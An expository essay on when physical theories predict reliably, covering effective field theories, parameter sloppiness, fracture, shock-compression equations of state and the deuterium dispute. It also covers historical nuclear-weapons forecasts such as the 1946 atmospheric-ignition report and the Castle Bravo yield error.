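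According to *Idealizations and analogies* (2021), the class of a system with short-range forces depends essentially on the number of dimensions of space and the symmetry of the spins, meaning whether they can point along one axis, in a plane or in any direction. Disorder can also matter. When chemists replace some of the iron in iron fluoride with non-magnetic zinc, the random gaps still affect the crystal's large-scale behaviour and move it to another class. Holovatch gives a rule for when this happens, called the Harris criterion. Weak dilution does not change the exponents if the heat capacity of the pure material stays finite at T_c. It does for magnets whose spins can point in any direction, but not for iron fluoride. A physicist can apply the rule before any experiment on the diluted crystal, but only if they know that the gaps are there.

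### Fermi's theory of beta decay

An *effective theory* describes physics at one range of scales and sums up all finer detail in a few measured constants. The standard example is Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, which physicists used to predict how rarely neutrinos react. Fermi assumed that the four particles involved (neutron, proton, electron and neutrino) interact at a single point, with a strength given by one constant, G_F. In fact, a heavy particle called the W boson carries the interaction over a very short distance. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) reports a mass of 80,360 ± 10 MeV (about 80 GeV), more than 80 times that of a proton.

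Bechtle, Chall and colleagues (2022), in *Bottoms Up*, show why Fermi could leave it out. If g is the strength with which the W couples to other particles, m its mass and p the momentum it carries (in units of energy), then the strength of the interaction is proportional to

g²/(m² − p²) = (g²/m²)(1 + p²/m² + …).

G_F is proportional to the constant g²/m², so by measuring G_F, physicists included nearly all of the W's effect without knowing that the W existed. They left out terms of order p²/m² and smaller. In a beta decay that releases about 1 MeV, p²/m² is roughly (1/80,000)², or 1.6 parts in ten billion, which is far too small for any beta-decay experiment to detect.

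The omitted term reaches 1% at 8 GeV and 25% at 40 GeV. Nobody could have calculated those energies from G_F alone, because G_F depends only on the ratio of g to m. If the W had half the mass and half the coupling, beta decays would have been the same, but Fermi's theory would have failed at half the energy.

Fermi's equations show that the theory must fail at some energy, because the calculated probability of a reaction rises with energy until it exceeds one. Bechtle and colleagues put this limit at about 300 GeV, which is 1/√G_F, and *Probing New Physics* puts it at 600 GeV. New physics had to appear by then, but the limit was a poor estimate of where the theory stops being useful. *Resurrecting the Standard Model Effective Field Theory interferences at colliders* (2025) notes that the theory already stops giving useful predictions when the energy approaches the mass of the W.

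The energies in use must therefore be far below the mass of whatever the theory omits, but the theory also needs the right symmetries. Until 1956, physicists left out every term that would have violated parity, which made the theory badly wrong about cobalt-60. A wide gap in scale does not reduce this kind of error.

How much a theory predicts also depends on how many unknown constants it has. Fermi's theory needed very few. Physicists now treat the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, as an effective theory too, and add terms for the effects of particles too heavy to produce. Bechtle and colleagues count 2,499 independent terms at the first level that matters for the Large Hadron Collider, each with its own unknown constant. Experiments can limit some of these constants, but so many can vary that the theory in its general form predicts little about what the new particles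 would be.

### The decoupling theorem

In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved the *decoupling theorem*. At energies far below a heavy particle's mass, the particle affects light particles in only two ways. It changes the values of constants such as masses and charges, which physicists have to measure anyway, and it adds corrections that shrink as its mass increases. Physicists working at low energies can therefore ignore the heavy particle and use the measured constants. This is why they could develop an extremely accurate theory of electrons and light without knowing about the W boson or the top quark.

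*Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) lists three conditions for the theorem. The masses must be well separated, the energies must be small compared with the heavy masses, and the complete theory must be *renormalizable*, meaning that a finite number of measured constants is enough for predictions at every energy. *Quantum Corrections in the Resonance Chiral Theory* adds that the theorem does not apply to theories that treat left-handed and right-handed particles differently, or to theories with spontaneously broken symmetries, where the equations have a symmetry that the lowest-energy state lacks.

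The weak interaction has both of these features, so the theorem does not strictly cover Fermi's theory, the best-known effective theory. Fermi's theory works because of the expansion in p²/m², which physicists can check directly now that the W is known. *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms* calls the weak interaction a prominent example of non-decoupling. Theorists cannot simply delete the top quark, the heaviest known particle, from the theory, because the theory requires it as the bottom quark's partner.

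Heavy particles can therefore affect measurements made at energies too low to create them. The Standard Model predicts a W mass of 80,353 ± 6 MeV from the mass of another particle, the Z, and other measured quantities. Undiscovered heavy particles could shift the true value away from this prediction. The CMS result agrees with the prediction, but an earlier measurement by the CDF experiment, 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, does not. The CMS Collaboration describes the disagreement as a major puzzle.

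### Models that depend on a few combinations of parameters

Models in biology and other sciences often have dozens of parameters that nobody knows accurately, yet still make good predictions. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna, 2013) argues that the reason is much the same as in physics. The paper uses Fisher information, which measures how easily someone could distinguish two slightly different parameter settings from the model's output. It calls combinations of parameters "stiff" if they strongly affect the output and "sloppy" if they hardly affect it.

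Their simplest model is a row of sites along which particles hop at random. Its seven parameters are the probabilities of staying put or of moving one, two or three sites to the left or right. After a single hop, an observer can measure all seven equally well. After many hops, three combinations dominate what the observer sees: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and the diffusion constant, which sets how fast they spread. The first is zero if the number of particles is conserved, and the drift is zero if left and right are equivalent. With this conservation law and symmetry, only the diffusion constant is left to measure.

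Machta and colleagues found a similar pattern in an Ising model with 13 parameters. Most of the parameters showed no such ordering when they looked at every spin, but when they looked only at widely spaced spins, the temperature and the magnetic field still had strong effects while the effects of the others faded. In the models they examined of radioactive decay, a cell signalling pathway and a neural network, measuring the sloppiest parameter combinations would take at least ten billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest one. *Invariance before structure* (2026) connects this kind of compression with claims that differently built neural networks learn similar internal representations.

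A model of a cell usually has no clear gap between small and large scales, so renormalization can't simplify it as it does a model of a magnet. Researchers can still find numerically which combinations of parameters are stiff, meaning that they strongly affect the model's predictions. But a combination that is sloppy, or has little effect, for one set of observations may be stiff for another, which limits the use of this analysis for extrapolation.

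Suppose particles in one row of sites hop one site left or right with equal probability at each step. In a second row, they stay put three-quarters of the time and otherwise hop two sites left or right with equal probability. Both rows have the same diffusion constant, and after 100 steps the typical distance from the start is 10 sites. Yet a particle in the second row is more than four times as likely to be at least 60 sites away. Someone who had measured only the typical spread would see no need to know which rule applied, and would mispredict how often particles travel that far.

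### When one small detail decides the outcome

Fracture depends on rare details in this way. The stiffness of a glass rod is an average over all its atoms, so two rods from the same batch have nearly the same stiffness. Their strengths can differ, because each depends on the worst crack in the rod. In 1921 the engineer Alan Griffith used conservation of energy to work out when a crack will spread. A spreading crack releases elastic energy from the stretched glass around it, but creating new surface takes energy. For a crack of length 2a, the two balance when the stress equals √(2Eγ/πa), where E is the stiffness and γ is the energy needed per unit of new surface.

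With typical values for glass (E of 70 billion pascals and γ of about 1 joule per square metre), a crack with a = 0.1 millimetres spreads under a stress of about 20 million pascals. If a is one nanometre, a few atoms across, the stress needed is over 6 billion pascals. Averaging the glass's properties over blocks would preserve the stiffness but erase the crack. Griffith's formula works well once someone has found and measured the crack, so the averaged description lacks an initial condition rather than a law.

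Other failures occur when the small scale is no longer much smaller than the large one. Engineers treat air as a continuous fluid because a molecule at sea level travels only about 70 nanometres between collisions, so even a tiny volume contains enough collisions to average over. At an altitude of 120 kilometres, a molecule travels about three metres between collisions, roughly the size of a small spacecraft. No volume is both much smaller than the craft and large enough to average over, so viscosity stops being a useful description of the air. Mass, momentum and energy are still conserved, but engineers have to model molecular collisions statistically instead.

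Large-scale predictions can succeed even at a critical point, where fluctuations occur at every size from a few atoms upwards. Renormalization works there because physicists observe the system at scales far larger than an atom and because the patterns repeat from one scale to the next. Fluctuations of every size therefore don't prevent prediction, as long as a calculation can show how each scale leads to the next.

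### What philosophers dispute

The philosopher Robert Batterman thinks that a description of the atoms cannot explain universality. According to *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026), he argues that explaining it depends on mathematical operations with no counterpart in any finite, lower-level description. For instance, a true critical point exists only in an infinitely large system, but every real sample is finite. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) argues that large-scale behaviour can be new and still follow from the theory of the parts.

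Both sides can cite computer simulations. Pelissetto and Vicari list values of β close to 0.326 from simulations of finite grids, so researchers can get the exponent from a finite description. But they do so by tracking how the results change with the size of the grid, and renormalization theory explains those changes. The dispute matters little for prediction because both sides accept the same exponents.

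Porter Williams argues that effective theories show which parts of present physics to believe, because they identify the parts that would stay the same whatever happens at much smaller scales. Laura Ruetsche replies that renormalization compares only theories of a kind physicists already know how to write down. It can show that small-scale differences among those theories matter less at larger scales, but a future theory may be of another kind, which the calculation does not cover.

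The history of beta decay partly supports both of them. When physicists found that beta decay violates parity conservation, Fermi's calculated spread of electron energies remained correct, as Williams would expect of a result that does not depend on finer detail. But for more than twenty years nearly everyone had compared only theories that conserve parity. The true theory was not among them, so comparing more of them would not have revealed the mistake.

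## Equations of state at extreme pressures and temperatures

The pressure at the centre of the Earth is about 360 gigapascals (GPa), or 3.6 million atmospheres, and inside larger planets it can exceed 1,000 GPa. Physicists can reach a few hundred GPa by squeezing a speck of material between two diamonds. To go much higher, they usually send a shock wave through the sample with a gun, an explosive, a magnetic field or a laser. The sample lasts for a millionth of a second or less, and no pressure gauge would survive inside it. Physicists instead measure two speeds and use the conservation laws to calculate the pressure from them.

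### Pressure from two speeds

Suppose a piston suddenly starts pushing into a block of material at a constant speed u_p, called the *particle speed*. The material touching the piston must move at the same speed. The boundary between the moving and still material, called the shock front, travels ahead of the piston at a higher speed U_s. The material has density ρ₀, pressure P₀ and internal energy per unit mass e₀ ahead of the front, and ρ, P and e behind it.

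Take a column with a cross-section of one unit of area and follow it for one unit of time. The front passes through a length U_s of material, whose mass is ρ₀U_s. Meanwhile the piston advances by u_p, so the same mass now fills only the length U_s − u_p. Conservation of mass therefore gives

ρ₀U_s = ρ(U_s − u_p).

All of this mass has gained the speed u_p under a net force of P − P₀, so conservation of momentum gives

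P − P₀ = ρ₀U_s u_p.

The piston has done an amount of work Pu_p, which has become internal and kinetic energy:

Pu_p = ρ₀U_s(e − e₀ + ½u_p²).

Eliminating the speeds from the third equation using the first two gives e − e₀ = ½(P + P₀)(1/ρ₀ − 1/ρ). Physicists call the three equations the *Rankine-Hugoniot relations*. They relate five quantities (ρ, P, e, U_s and u_p), so experimenters need to measure only two, as *Dynamic compression of glassy GeO2 up to the TPa range* (2025) points out. The derivation assumes a flat, steady shock but nothing about what the material is made of.

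Copper has a density of 8.93 g/cm³, and shock experiments on it fit the line U_s = 3.94 + 1.49u_p, where U_s is the shock speed and u_p is the particle speed, both in km/s. At a particle speed of 1 km/s, the shock speed is 5.43 km/s. Conservation of mass and momentum then give a density of about 10.9 g/cm³ and a pressure of about 48.5 GPa behind the shock.

| Quantity behind the shock | Calculation | Result |
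|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 8,930 × 5,430 × 1,000 | 48.5 GPa |
| Density relative to the start | 5.43 / (5.43 − 1) | 1.23, or 23% compression |
| Gain in internal energy | ½ × 1,000² | 0.5 million joules per kilogram |

The energy in the last row would be the same for glass or hydrogen at that particle speed, provided the starting pressure is negligible. But the temperature depends on the material's heat capacity. Collins, Da Silva and colleagues, in *Equation of state measurements of hydrogen isotopes on Nova*, note that experimenters have to measure the temperature separately, often from the light the sample emits.

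The straight line for copper is a constitutive relation, and no conservation law requires it to continue beyond the measurements. The states a material can reach from one starting point by a single shock form a curve called its *Hugoniot*. Each experiment adds one point to the curve, but the conservation laws do not determine where the next point will lie.

### The fourfold limit

The Rankine-Hugoniot relations explain why a shock can compress argon, or any other monatomic ideal gas, at most fourfold. The equation of state of such a gas is e = 3P/2ρ. If the shock is so strong that P₀ and e₀ are negligible, the energy relation becomes 3P/2ρ = ½P(1/ρ₀ − 1/ρ). The pressure cancels, leaving ρ = 4ρ₀.

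This limit eventually applies to solids too, because enough heat breaks any material into nuclei and free electrons that behave much like a monatomic gas. Copper's fitted line must therefore bend at some speed. If it held at all speeds, the compression would level off at 1.49/0.49, or about 3, rather than at this limit.

Aluminium's line bends. Hicks, Boehly and colleagues (2008), in *Laser driven single shock compression of fluid deuterium*, fitted the aluminium data with a slope of 1.32 up to a particle speed of 6.8 km/s and 1.17 above it. Extrapolating the lower-speed fit to 20 km/s would give a pressure about 7% too high and a density about 12% too low.

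A shock can also compress a material to more than four times its initial density on the way to the limit. This happens when processes such as breaking molecules apart or removing electrons from atoms absorb energy without adding to the pressure.

### How physicists build the tables

Simulations of planets, fusion capsules and nuclear weapons need the pressure and energy at every density and temperature the material might reach, which is far more than one Hugoniot curve provides. Physicists supply these values as tables. Crockett and Freibert (2021) describe the standard method in *Equation of State*, a history of this work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The method calculates the free energy F as the sum of contributions from the cold, motionless crystal, the vibration of the nuclei and the electrons excited by heat. Modellers then derive both pressure and internal energy from F by differentiation,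 which keeps the two consistent with each other.

At low pressure, modellers fit the cold part to measurements. A common choice is the Birch-Murnaghan formula, in which x = ρ/ρ₀:

P = (3K/2)(x^(7/3) − x^(5/3))[1 + ¾(K′ − 4)(x^(2/3) − 1)].

K is the material's resistance to compression at zero pressure, and K′ is the rate at which that resistance grows with pressure. For copper, the shock line implies a K of about 139 GPa and a K′ of about 5. At 23% compression, the formula gives 47 GPa. The shock pressure is higher, at 48.5 GPa, because the shock also heats the copper.

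This formula fails at very high compression. With K′ at 5, it gives a pressure that eventually rises as the cube of the density, so doubling the density multiplies the pressure by eight. In extremely compressed matter the actual factor is only 3.2, because most of the pressure comes from electrons that move almost freely.

Modellers therefore need a different description for the highest pressures and temperatures in the table. Thomas-Fermi theory, from the 1920s, treats the electrons as a gas spread smoothly around each nucleus and ignores the separate shells they actually occupy. It becomes more accurate as compression forces the shells together. At very high temperatures, modellers can use the even simpler ideal plasma description, in which pressure depends only on temperature and the number of particles per unit volume. A fully ionized copper atom counts as 30 particles, its nucleus and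 29 electrons.

Crockett and Freibert describe tables for metals from 1945 that used compression data up to about 10 GPa and a version of Thomas-Fermi theory from about 7,500 GPa, with an interpolated curve across the gap. The copper example above falls inside that gap. Los Alamos later collected its tables in a database called SESAME, which it released in 1979, and adjusted many of the cold curves to match shock experiments. Crockett and Freibert say data and theory now overlap much more closely.

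A smooth curve through the gap can miss a change of crystal structure, which can alter the density abruptly. For example, *Observation of Body-Centered Cubic Iron above 200 Gigapascals* (2025) reports that iron squeezed between diamonds takes on the same atomic arrangement it has at room pressure, although many tables assume a more tightly packed one at such high pressures.

The other is the electron shells. In *Shock Hugoniot of diamond from 3 to 80 TPa*, Swift, Kritcher and colleagues (2022) sent shocks inwards through a sphere and used X-rays to track the shock front and the density behind it. Their results agreed with density functional theory, which calculates the quantum states of the electrons from their density, and differed significantly from Thomas-Fermi theory. The measurements extend to ten times the pressure at which the 1945 tables began to rely on Thomas-Fermi theory, so the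 tables began to rely on it at much too low a pressure, at least for shocked carbon.

The same problem affects aluminium, which physicists often use as a reference material. *Aluminum wide-range EOS sensitivity in Z-pinch dynamic-hohlraum liner-foam impact and outgoing radiation* (2026) compares a table based on density functional theory with an older type based on a modified Thomas-Fermi model. In warm, dense aluminium, the older table usually overestimates the electron pressure, partly because it omits electron shells.

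Electron shells also produce bends in the Hugoniot. *First-principles Equation of State and Shock Compression Predictions of Warm Dense Hydrocarbons* (2017) reports a single compression peak for hydrocarbons, where the shock strips carbon's innermost shell, while heavier elements have two peaks from two shells. In *Equation of state and transport coefficients of warm dense aluminum* (2026), the calculated curve for aluminium turns back several times above 12 g/cm³, about 4.4 times the starting density. The models' predictions differ there, but existing measurements are too imprecise to distinguish between them.

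Where experiments are missing, modellers increasingly use *first-principles* calculations, which start from nuclei and electrons rather than from fitted material properties. *First-Principles Equation of State Database for Warm Dense Matter Computation* (Militzer, González-Cataldo and colleagues, 2020) combines about 5,000 simulations of 11 elements and various compounds. *An Uncertainty-Aware Equation of State for Gold* (Yang, 2025) attaches an uncertainty band to every entry in its table, though these bands can't reveal an error that all the underlying calculations share.

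Crockett and Freibert warn that even a poor table can reproduce a Hugoniot, because the Rankine-Hugoniot relations do not contain the temperature. The table's errors appear elsewhere, for example in the speed of sound or in how the material expands when the pressure drops.

### The deuterium dispute

Hydrogen should be the easiest element to describe because each atom has only one electron. Experimenters usually shock deuterium, its heavier form, which has nearly the same chemistry and is easier to measure. By the mid-1990s, experiments with gas guns had reached pressures of about 25 GPa, but planetary scientists and fusion researchers needed to know what happens around 100 GPa, where the molecules break into atoms.

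The SESAME table predicted slightly more than fourfold compression there. A newer model by the physicist Marvin Ross predicted nearly sixfold compression. Ross had set the model's one adjustable parameter using temperatures from gas-gun experiments.

Neither figure was absurd. Splitting a deuterium molecule takes 4.5 electronvolts. If the shock turned liquid deuterium into an ideal gas of separate atoms, the energy relation would give a compression of 6.3 at 100 GPa and 4.15 at 1 TPa. This calculation leaves out the forces between tightly packed atoms, and the disagreement was largely about how much those forces matter.

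In 1997 a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported how much a shock driven by its Nova laser compressed liquid deuterium. As Collins and colleagues describe the method, the laser vaporized a plastic coating on an aluminium plate, which drove a shock through the plate and into deuterium at about 20 kelvin. X-rays shone through the side of the cell, and a fast camera recorded the moving edge of the aluminium and the shock front ahead of it. The edge gave the particle velocity u_p and the front gave the shock velocity U_s, so the team could calculate the pressure and density without an equation of state for any material. The deuterium reached about six times its initial density.

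Collins and colleagues pointed out that this would change the estimated distribution of mass inside Jupiter and improve the prospects for laser fusion, because the fuel would reach higher densities. Theorists responded quickly, and according to *Calculation of Shock Hugoniot Curves of Precompressed Liquid Deuterium*, several groups produced models with unknown parameters that they fitted, directly or indirectly, to the Nova data. The agreement of those models with the Nova data was therefore not independent evidence that the data were correct.

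Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories used another method. Their Z machine sends a large pulse of electric current to create a magnetic field that throws a metal plate at more than 20 km/s. In *Equation of State Measurements in Liquid Deuterium to 70 GPa*, Knudson, Hanson and colleagues (2001) fired such plates at an aluminium wall with liquid deuterium behind it. They measured the shock speed U_s in the deuterium and found its particle speed u_p by *impedance matching*. The aluminium and deuterium stay in contact, so they have the same pressure and speed at the boundary. The deuterium's state must therefore lie both on the line P = ρ₀U_s u_p and on the curve that aluminium follows as it expands. The point where the two cross gives u_p.

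At 70 GPa, the Z results agreed with the SESAME table and with first-principles calculations, but contradicted the Nova results. Later Z experiments showed about fourfold compression at 100 GPa.

Both teams used the same conservation laws, but these laws magnify small errors in the speeds. Because the compression is U_s/(U_s − u_p), a 1% error in the ratio of the two speeds produces a 3% error in a fourfold compression and a 5% error in a sixfold one. A 9% error in the ratio is enough to change a compression of 4.2 to 6.

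Knudson and colleagues suggested several ways this could have happened at Nova. Nobody had tested the X-ray method on a material with a known Hugoniot. The Nova shocks lasted only a few billionths of a second, and simulations showed that even a modest change in pressure during that time could shift the calculated density by 10 to 15%. The aluminium plate might have melted at about the pressure where the unusual results began, which would have blurred its edge. But the Z method was new too, and it relied on a table for aluminium. To check the table, Knudson and colleagues let shocked aluminium expand into a light silica foam whose behaviour they had measured separately, and the results matched.

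Theory alone couldn't settle the matter. Hicks and colleagues recall that one first-principles method, which simulates quantum particles by sampling their possible paths, gave either 6 or 4.3, depending on an approximation needed to make the calculation manageable.

Experiments with converging explosions found a compression between 4 and 4.5, but they too used impedance matching, so either the laser or the X-ray method might have caused the disagreement. Hicks and colleagues separated the two by using a laser with impedance matching. Below 100 GPa they got 4.2, in line with the Z machine and the explosives, so the X-ray method was probably the cause. They could not determine exactly what had gone wrong with it, and said that someone should repeat the measurements. A model in *Tables of equation-of-state, thermodynamic properties, and shock Hugoniot* (2015) still agreed better with Nova than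 with Z.

In principle, Nova's method was more trustworthy because it used only the conservation laws and two measured speeds, while the Z team had to assume how aluminium behaves. But physicists had done little to test the X-ray method that Nova used, and they had already tested aluminium thoroughly.

Hicks and colleagues reported that compression rose suddenly to about 5 above 110 GPa, possibly a sign of a phase change, but better experiments did not confirm this. By then, physicists had replaced aluminium with quartz, a transparent reference in which they can track the shock continuously. Knudson and Desjarlais (2017), in *High-Precision Shock Wave Measurements of Deuterium*, used quartz to cut the uncertainty in density to between 1.5 and 1.9%. Fernandez-Pañella, Millot and colleagues (2019), in *Shock Compression of Liquid Deuterium up to 1 TPa*, used lasers and also found a compression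 of about 4.5 near the peak. At higher pressures, compression fell to about 4.35 and stayed there up to 550 GPa.

The data were precise enough to show that the theories were slightly wrong. Density functional theory needs an approximation for how electrons avoid one another, and Knudson and Desjarlais found that no single version correctly predicted both the start of molecular breakup and the peak compression. Above 250 GPa, deuterium was more compressible than first-principles models predicted. Fernandez-Pañella and colleagues considered whether energy was escaping from the shock, which would make the calculation invalid. They estimated that radiation carried off less than a thousandth of the energy flowing into the shock and that heat conduction was too slow to matter, so they attributed the discrepancy to the models. An error of 1.5 to 3% in the models' internal energy would explain it.

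The most recent calculations still don't fully match the measurements. In *Deep Variational Free Energy Calculation of Hydrogen Hugoniot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) used three neural networks to represent the possible states of the nuclei and electrons, and trained them to minimize the free energy rather than to fit shock data. By a theorem of quantum statistics, no trial description can have a free energy below the true value, so a lower result is always better. Their peak compression was 4.61, slightly above the measurements, but their results at higher temperatures fell within the experimental error. They note that different calculations still disagree considerably near 10,000 degrees. For the hydrogen and helium mixture found in giant planets, *First-principles simulation of shocked H-He mixture along the principal Hugoniot* (2026) reproduces the overall rise of temperature with pressure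 seen in experiments.

### Ramp compression

Experimenters can't use a single shock to study a cold solid at several terapascals, because the shock heats the material too much. Diamond, for instance, melts under a shock a little above 1 TPa. *Ramp compression* avoids most of the heating by raising the pressure smoothly over billionths of a second. The wasted heat in a weak shock grows roughly as the cube of the jump in pressure, so dividing one jump into ten equal steps reduces it about a hundredfold. A smooth ramp is effectively a very large number of tiny steps. The conservation laws apply to each step, so a small increase du in the particle speed raises the pressure by ρ₀C du, where C is the speed at which that step travels through the original thickness of the sample. Experimenters measure C by comparing arrival times in samples of different thickness, then add up the steps.

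In 2014 Raymond Smith and colleagues ramp-compressed diamond to 5 TPa, almost fourteen times the pressure at the Earth's centre, and reached 3.7 times its normal density. By then, theorists had been predicting for about thirty years that diamond would turn into a denser crystal called BC8 at around 1 TPa. But in 2021 Amy Lazicki and colleagues took X-ray diffraction patterns of ramp-compressed diamond and found that it was still diamond at 2 TPa.

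The prediction was for the most stable arrangement of the atoms, which an equation of state normally assumes the material has reached. In a cold solid, the atoms may be unable to rearrange themselves in a few billionths of a second, so a table that is correct for the stable state can still give the wrong result for the experiment.

In *Single-crystal X-ray diffraction of BC8 carbon near terapascal pressures*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached BC8 by first melting diamond with a laser-driven shock of more than 1.1 TPa. As the shock weakened, the liquid carbon froze into BC8 at between 830 and 1,000 GPa. The evidence is X-ray spots from two laser shots. In one shot, the positions of three spots matched a single BC8 crystal to within 0.5 degrees, and in the other the match was to 1.6 degrees. Both shots gave a density of about 7.2 g/cm³, roughly twice that of ordinary diamond, with an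 uncertainty of 6%. This measurement is accurate enough to support the predicted structure, but not to choose between equations of state that differ by a few per cent.

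## Nuclear weapons predictions made with few tests or none

Nuclear weapons scientists have often had to predict explosions they could not test first. Their calculations combine the conservation laws with nuclear reaction rates and with equations of state, which they check against shock experiments. They used these calculations to show that an atomic bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire, but they underestimated the yield of one hydrogen bomb by more than half. Since the United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, its laboratories have had to judge ageing warheads without new nuclear explosions.

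### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might start nuclear reactions in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to form other nuclei. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, soon estimated that this would not happen, and Emil Konopinski did a more careful calculation. In August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Trinity, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report.

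Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the argument is an energy balance. The burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains at least as much energy from nuclear reactions as it loses. Energy is lost mainly because hot nuclei pass some of their energy to surrounding electrons, which emit X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. For each temperature of the nuclei, Konopinski and his co-authors calculated the temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as they received it. They then divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of gain to get what they called the safety factor, and the burning dies out if this is above 1.

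They could calculate the losses from well-tested theory. For the gains, they needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, which nobody had measured. They deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. In the most extreme version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react, whatever their energy, although electrical repulsion keeps most slow nuclei apart. They also assumed that every reaction would release 17.7 MeV, the energy from forming magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), although other likely outcomes release less.

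Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, by a factor of thousands at low temperatures. The lowest safety factor was about 1.6, according to the report's abstract, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reproduces. It occurs just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees. This factor understates the margin, because the calculation exaggerates the gains and omits a further loss, in which X-rays pick up extra energy from hot electrons on their way out.

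Reaching that temperature would be difficult in any case. Wiescher and Langanke say that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. The heated region would also have to be large, because an alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air and would carry its energy out of any much smaller fireball. Heating just the nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take more than 20,000 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), over 400 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, a 50-megaton Soviet device.

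This argument from size is weaker for another reaction, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into carbon and oxygen. These products stop after about 7 metres, and a sphere of that radius would need only about 40 megatons. An atomic bomb could put at most about 1% of its energy into heating the air in this way, but the 1946 report warned that a hydrogen bomb might do better. The energy balance again rules out this route. However large the bomb, each reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV, which would raise the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7.

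The report ended less confidently than it began. It left open a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and recommended further work because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". In October 1945, Teller had written to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the first test had carried a greater risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the earlier conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

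Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the missing reaction rates. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei proved less likely to fuse than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The 1946 report had used the highest rate that seemed physically possible, so better data was very unlikely to narrow its safety margin, whereas it could have moved an answer based on a best guess in either direction.

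Weaver and Wood (1979), in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, covered more of the possible kinds of burning. They analysed detonations in which the hot gas and its radiation reach similar temperatures, and detonations in which the gas stays much hotter. They concluded that neither kind could spread through the Earth's atmosphere or oceans under any circumstances. They calculated that an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the real one could burn, but igniting it would take about 20 million megatons.

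Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago branch of the bomb project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Bethe denied that any such probability had existed. Ignition, he wrote, "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The calculation supports Bethe, because comparing energy gains with losses determines whether ignition is possible, and here the losses were greater. But anyone deciding in July 1945 whether to proceed also had to consider the probability that the calculation contained a mistake or left out a process, which the energy comparison could not provide.

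The same physicists had little idea how powerful the Trinity bomb would be. Today I Found Out lists their bets in thousands of tons of TNT: 45 from Teller, 8 from Bethe, 0.3 from the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, and zero from Norman Ramsey. Isidor Rabi won with 18. Teller's guess was 150 times Oppenheimer's, but the argument that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere held for every guess.

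### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15, the largest of any American nuclear explosion. But *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives 6 megatons as the maximum predicted yield.

Bravo was the first American test of a dry fusion fuel containing lithium, which comes in two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the reaction releases energy and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. A fast neutron can also produce tritium from lithium-7. This reaction absorbs about 2.5 MeV, but the tritium then fuses, which releases far more energy, and a neutron is left over to cause other reactions. The designers left lithium-7's contribution out of their forecast.

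The extra energy came from the fuel, so it violated no conservation law. The forecasters had assumed that most of it would not be released.

The historian Lorna Arnold wrote that the Los Alamos designers had ignored lithium-7, realized their error and sent a warning that arrived too late. Wellerstein doubts that they "ignored" it. As he understands it, they were unsure how well lithium-7 would burn and had already planned to test it separately, without expecting much. If he is right, their problem was much like the one in the 1946 report, which also involved a reaction of unknown rate. The report assumed the highest possible rate, whereas the Bravo forecasters in effect assumed a rate near zero because that seemed most likely.

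A pessimistic bound for Bravo would have counted all the lithium as fuel and given a much higher maximum yield. That would have been the right number for deciding how far away people should be, but of little use to the designers, who wanted to know whether the bomb would work and needed a best estimate, which could be wrong in either direction. In the ignition problem, only errors in one direction mattered, so exaggerating the danger did no harm as long as the answer still came out safe.

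Forecasters can put a range around a point estimate by varying the numbers in their calculation, but the range covers only the processes they included. With lithium-7 left out, varying the other numbers would not have captured the uncertainty it caused.

The distance at which a blast wave reaches a given pressure grows roughly as the cube root of the yield, so a yield 2.5 times too high extended the blast damage by only about 36%. Radioactive fallout was a much greater problem, spreading over 7,000 square miles and reaching Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Wellerstein argues that the disaster was avoidable despite the uncertainty about the yield and the weather. A 1952 hydrogen bomb test on a coral reef had produced very similar contamination, but the wind carried it over open sea, and the only monitoring seems to have been on islands. Many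 planners therefore believed that the earlier test had produced very little fallout.

### Gates and cliffs

Public anger about Bravo contributed to a 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. After the United States stopped underground tests too, its weapons laboratories developed *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU), a method for assessing warheads without nuclear tests. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the method in Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*.

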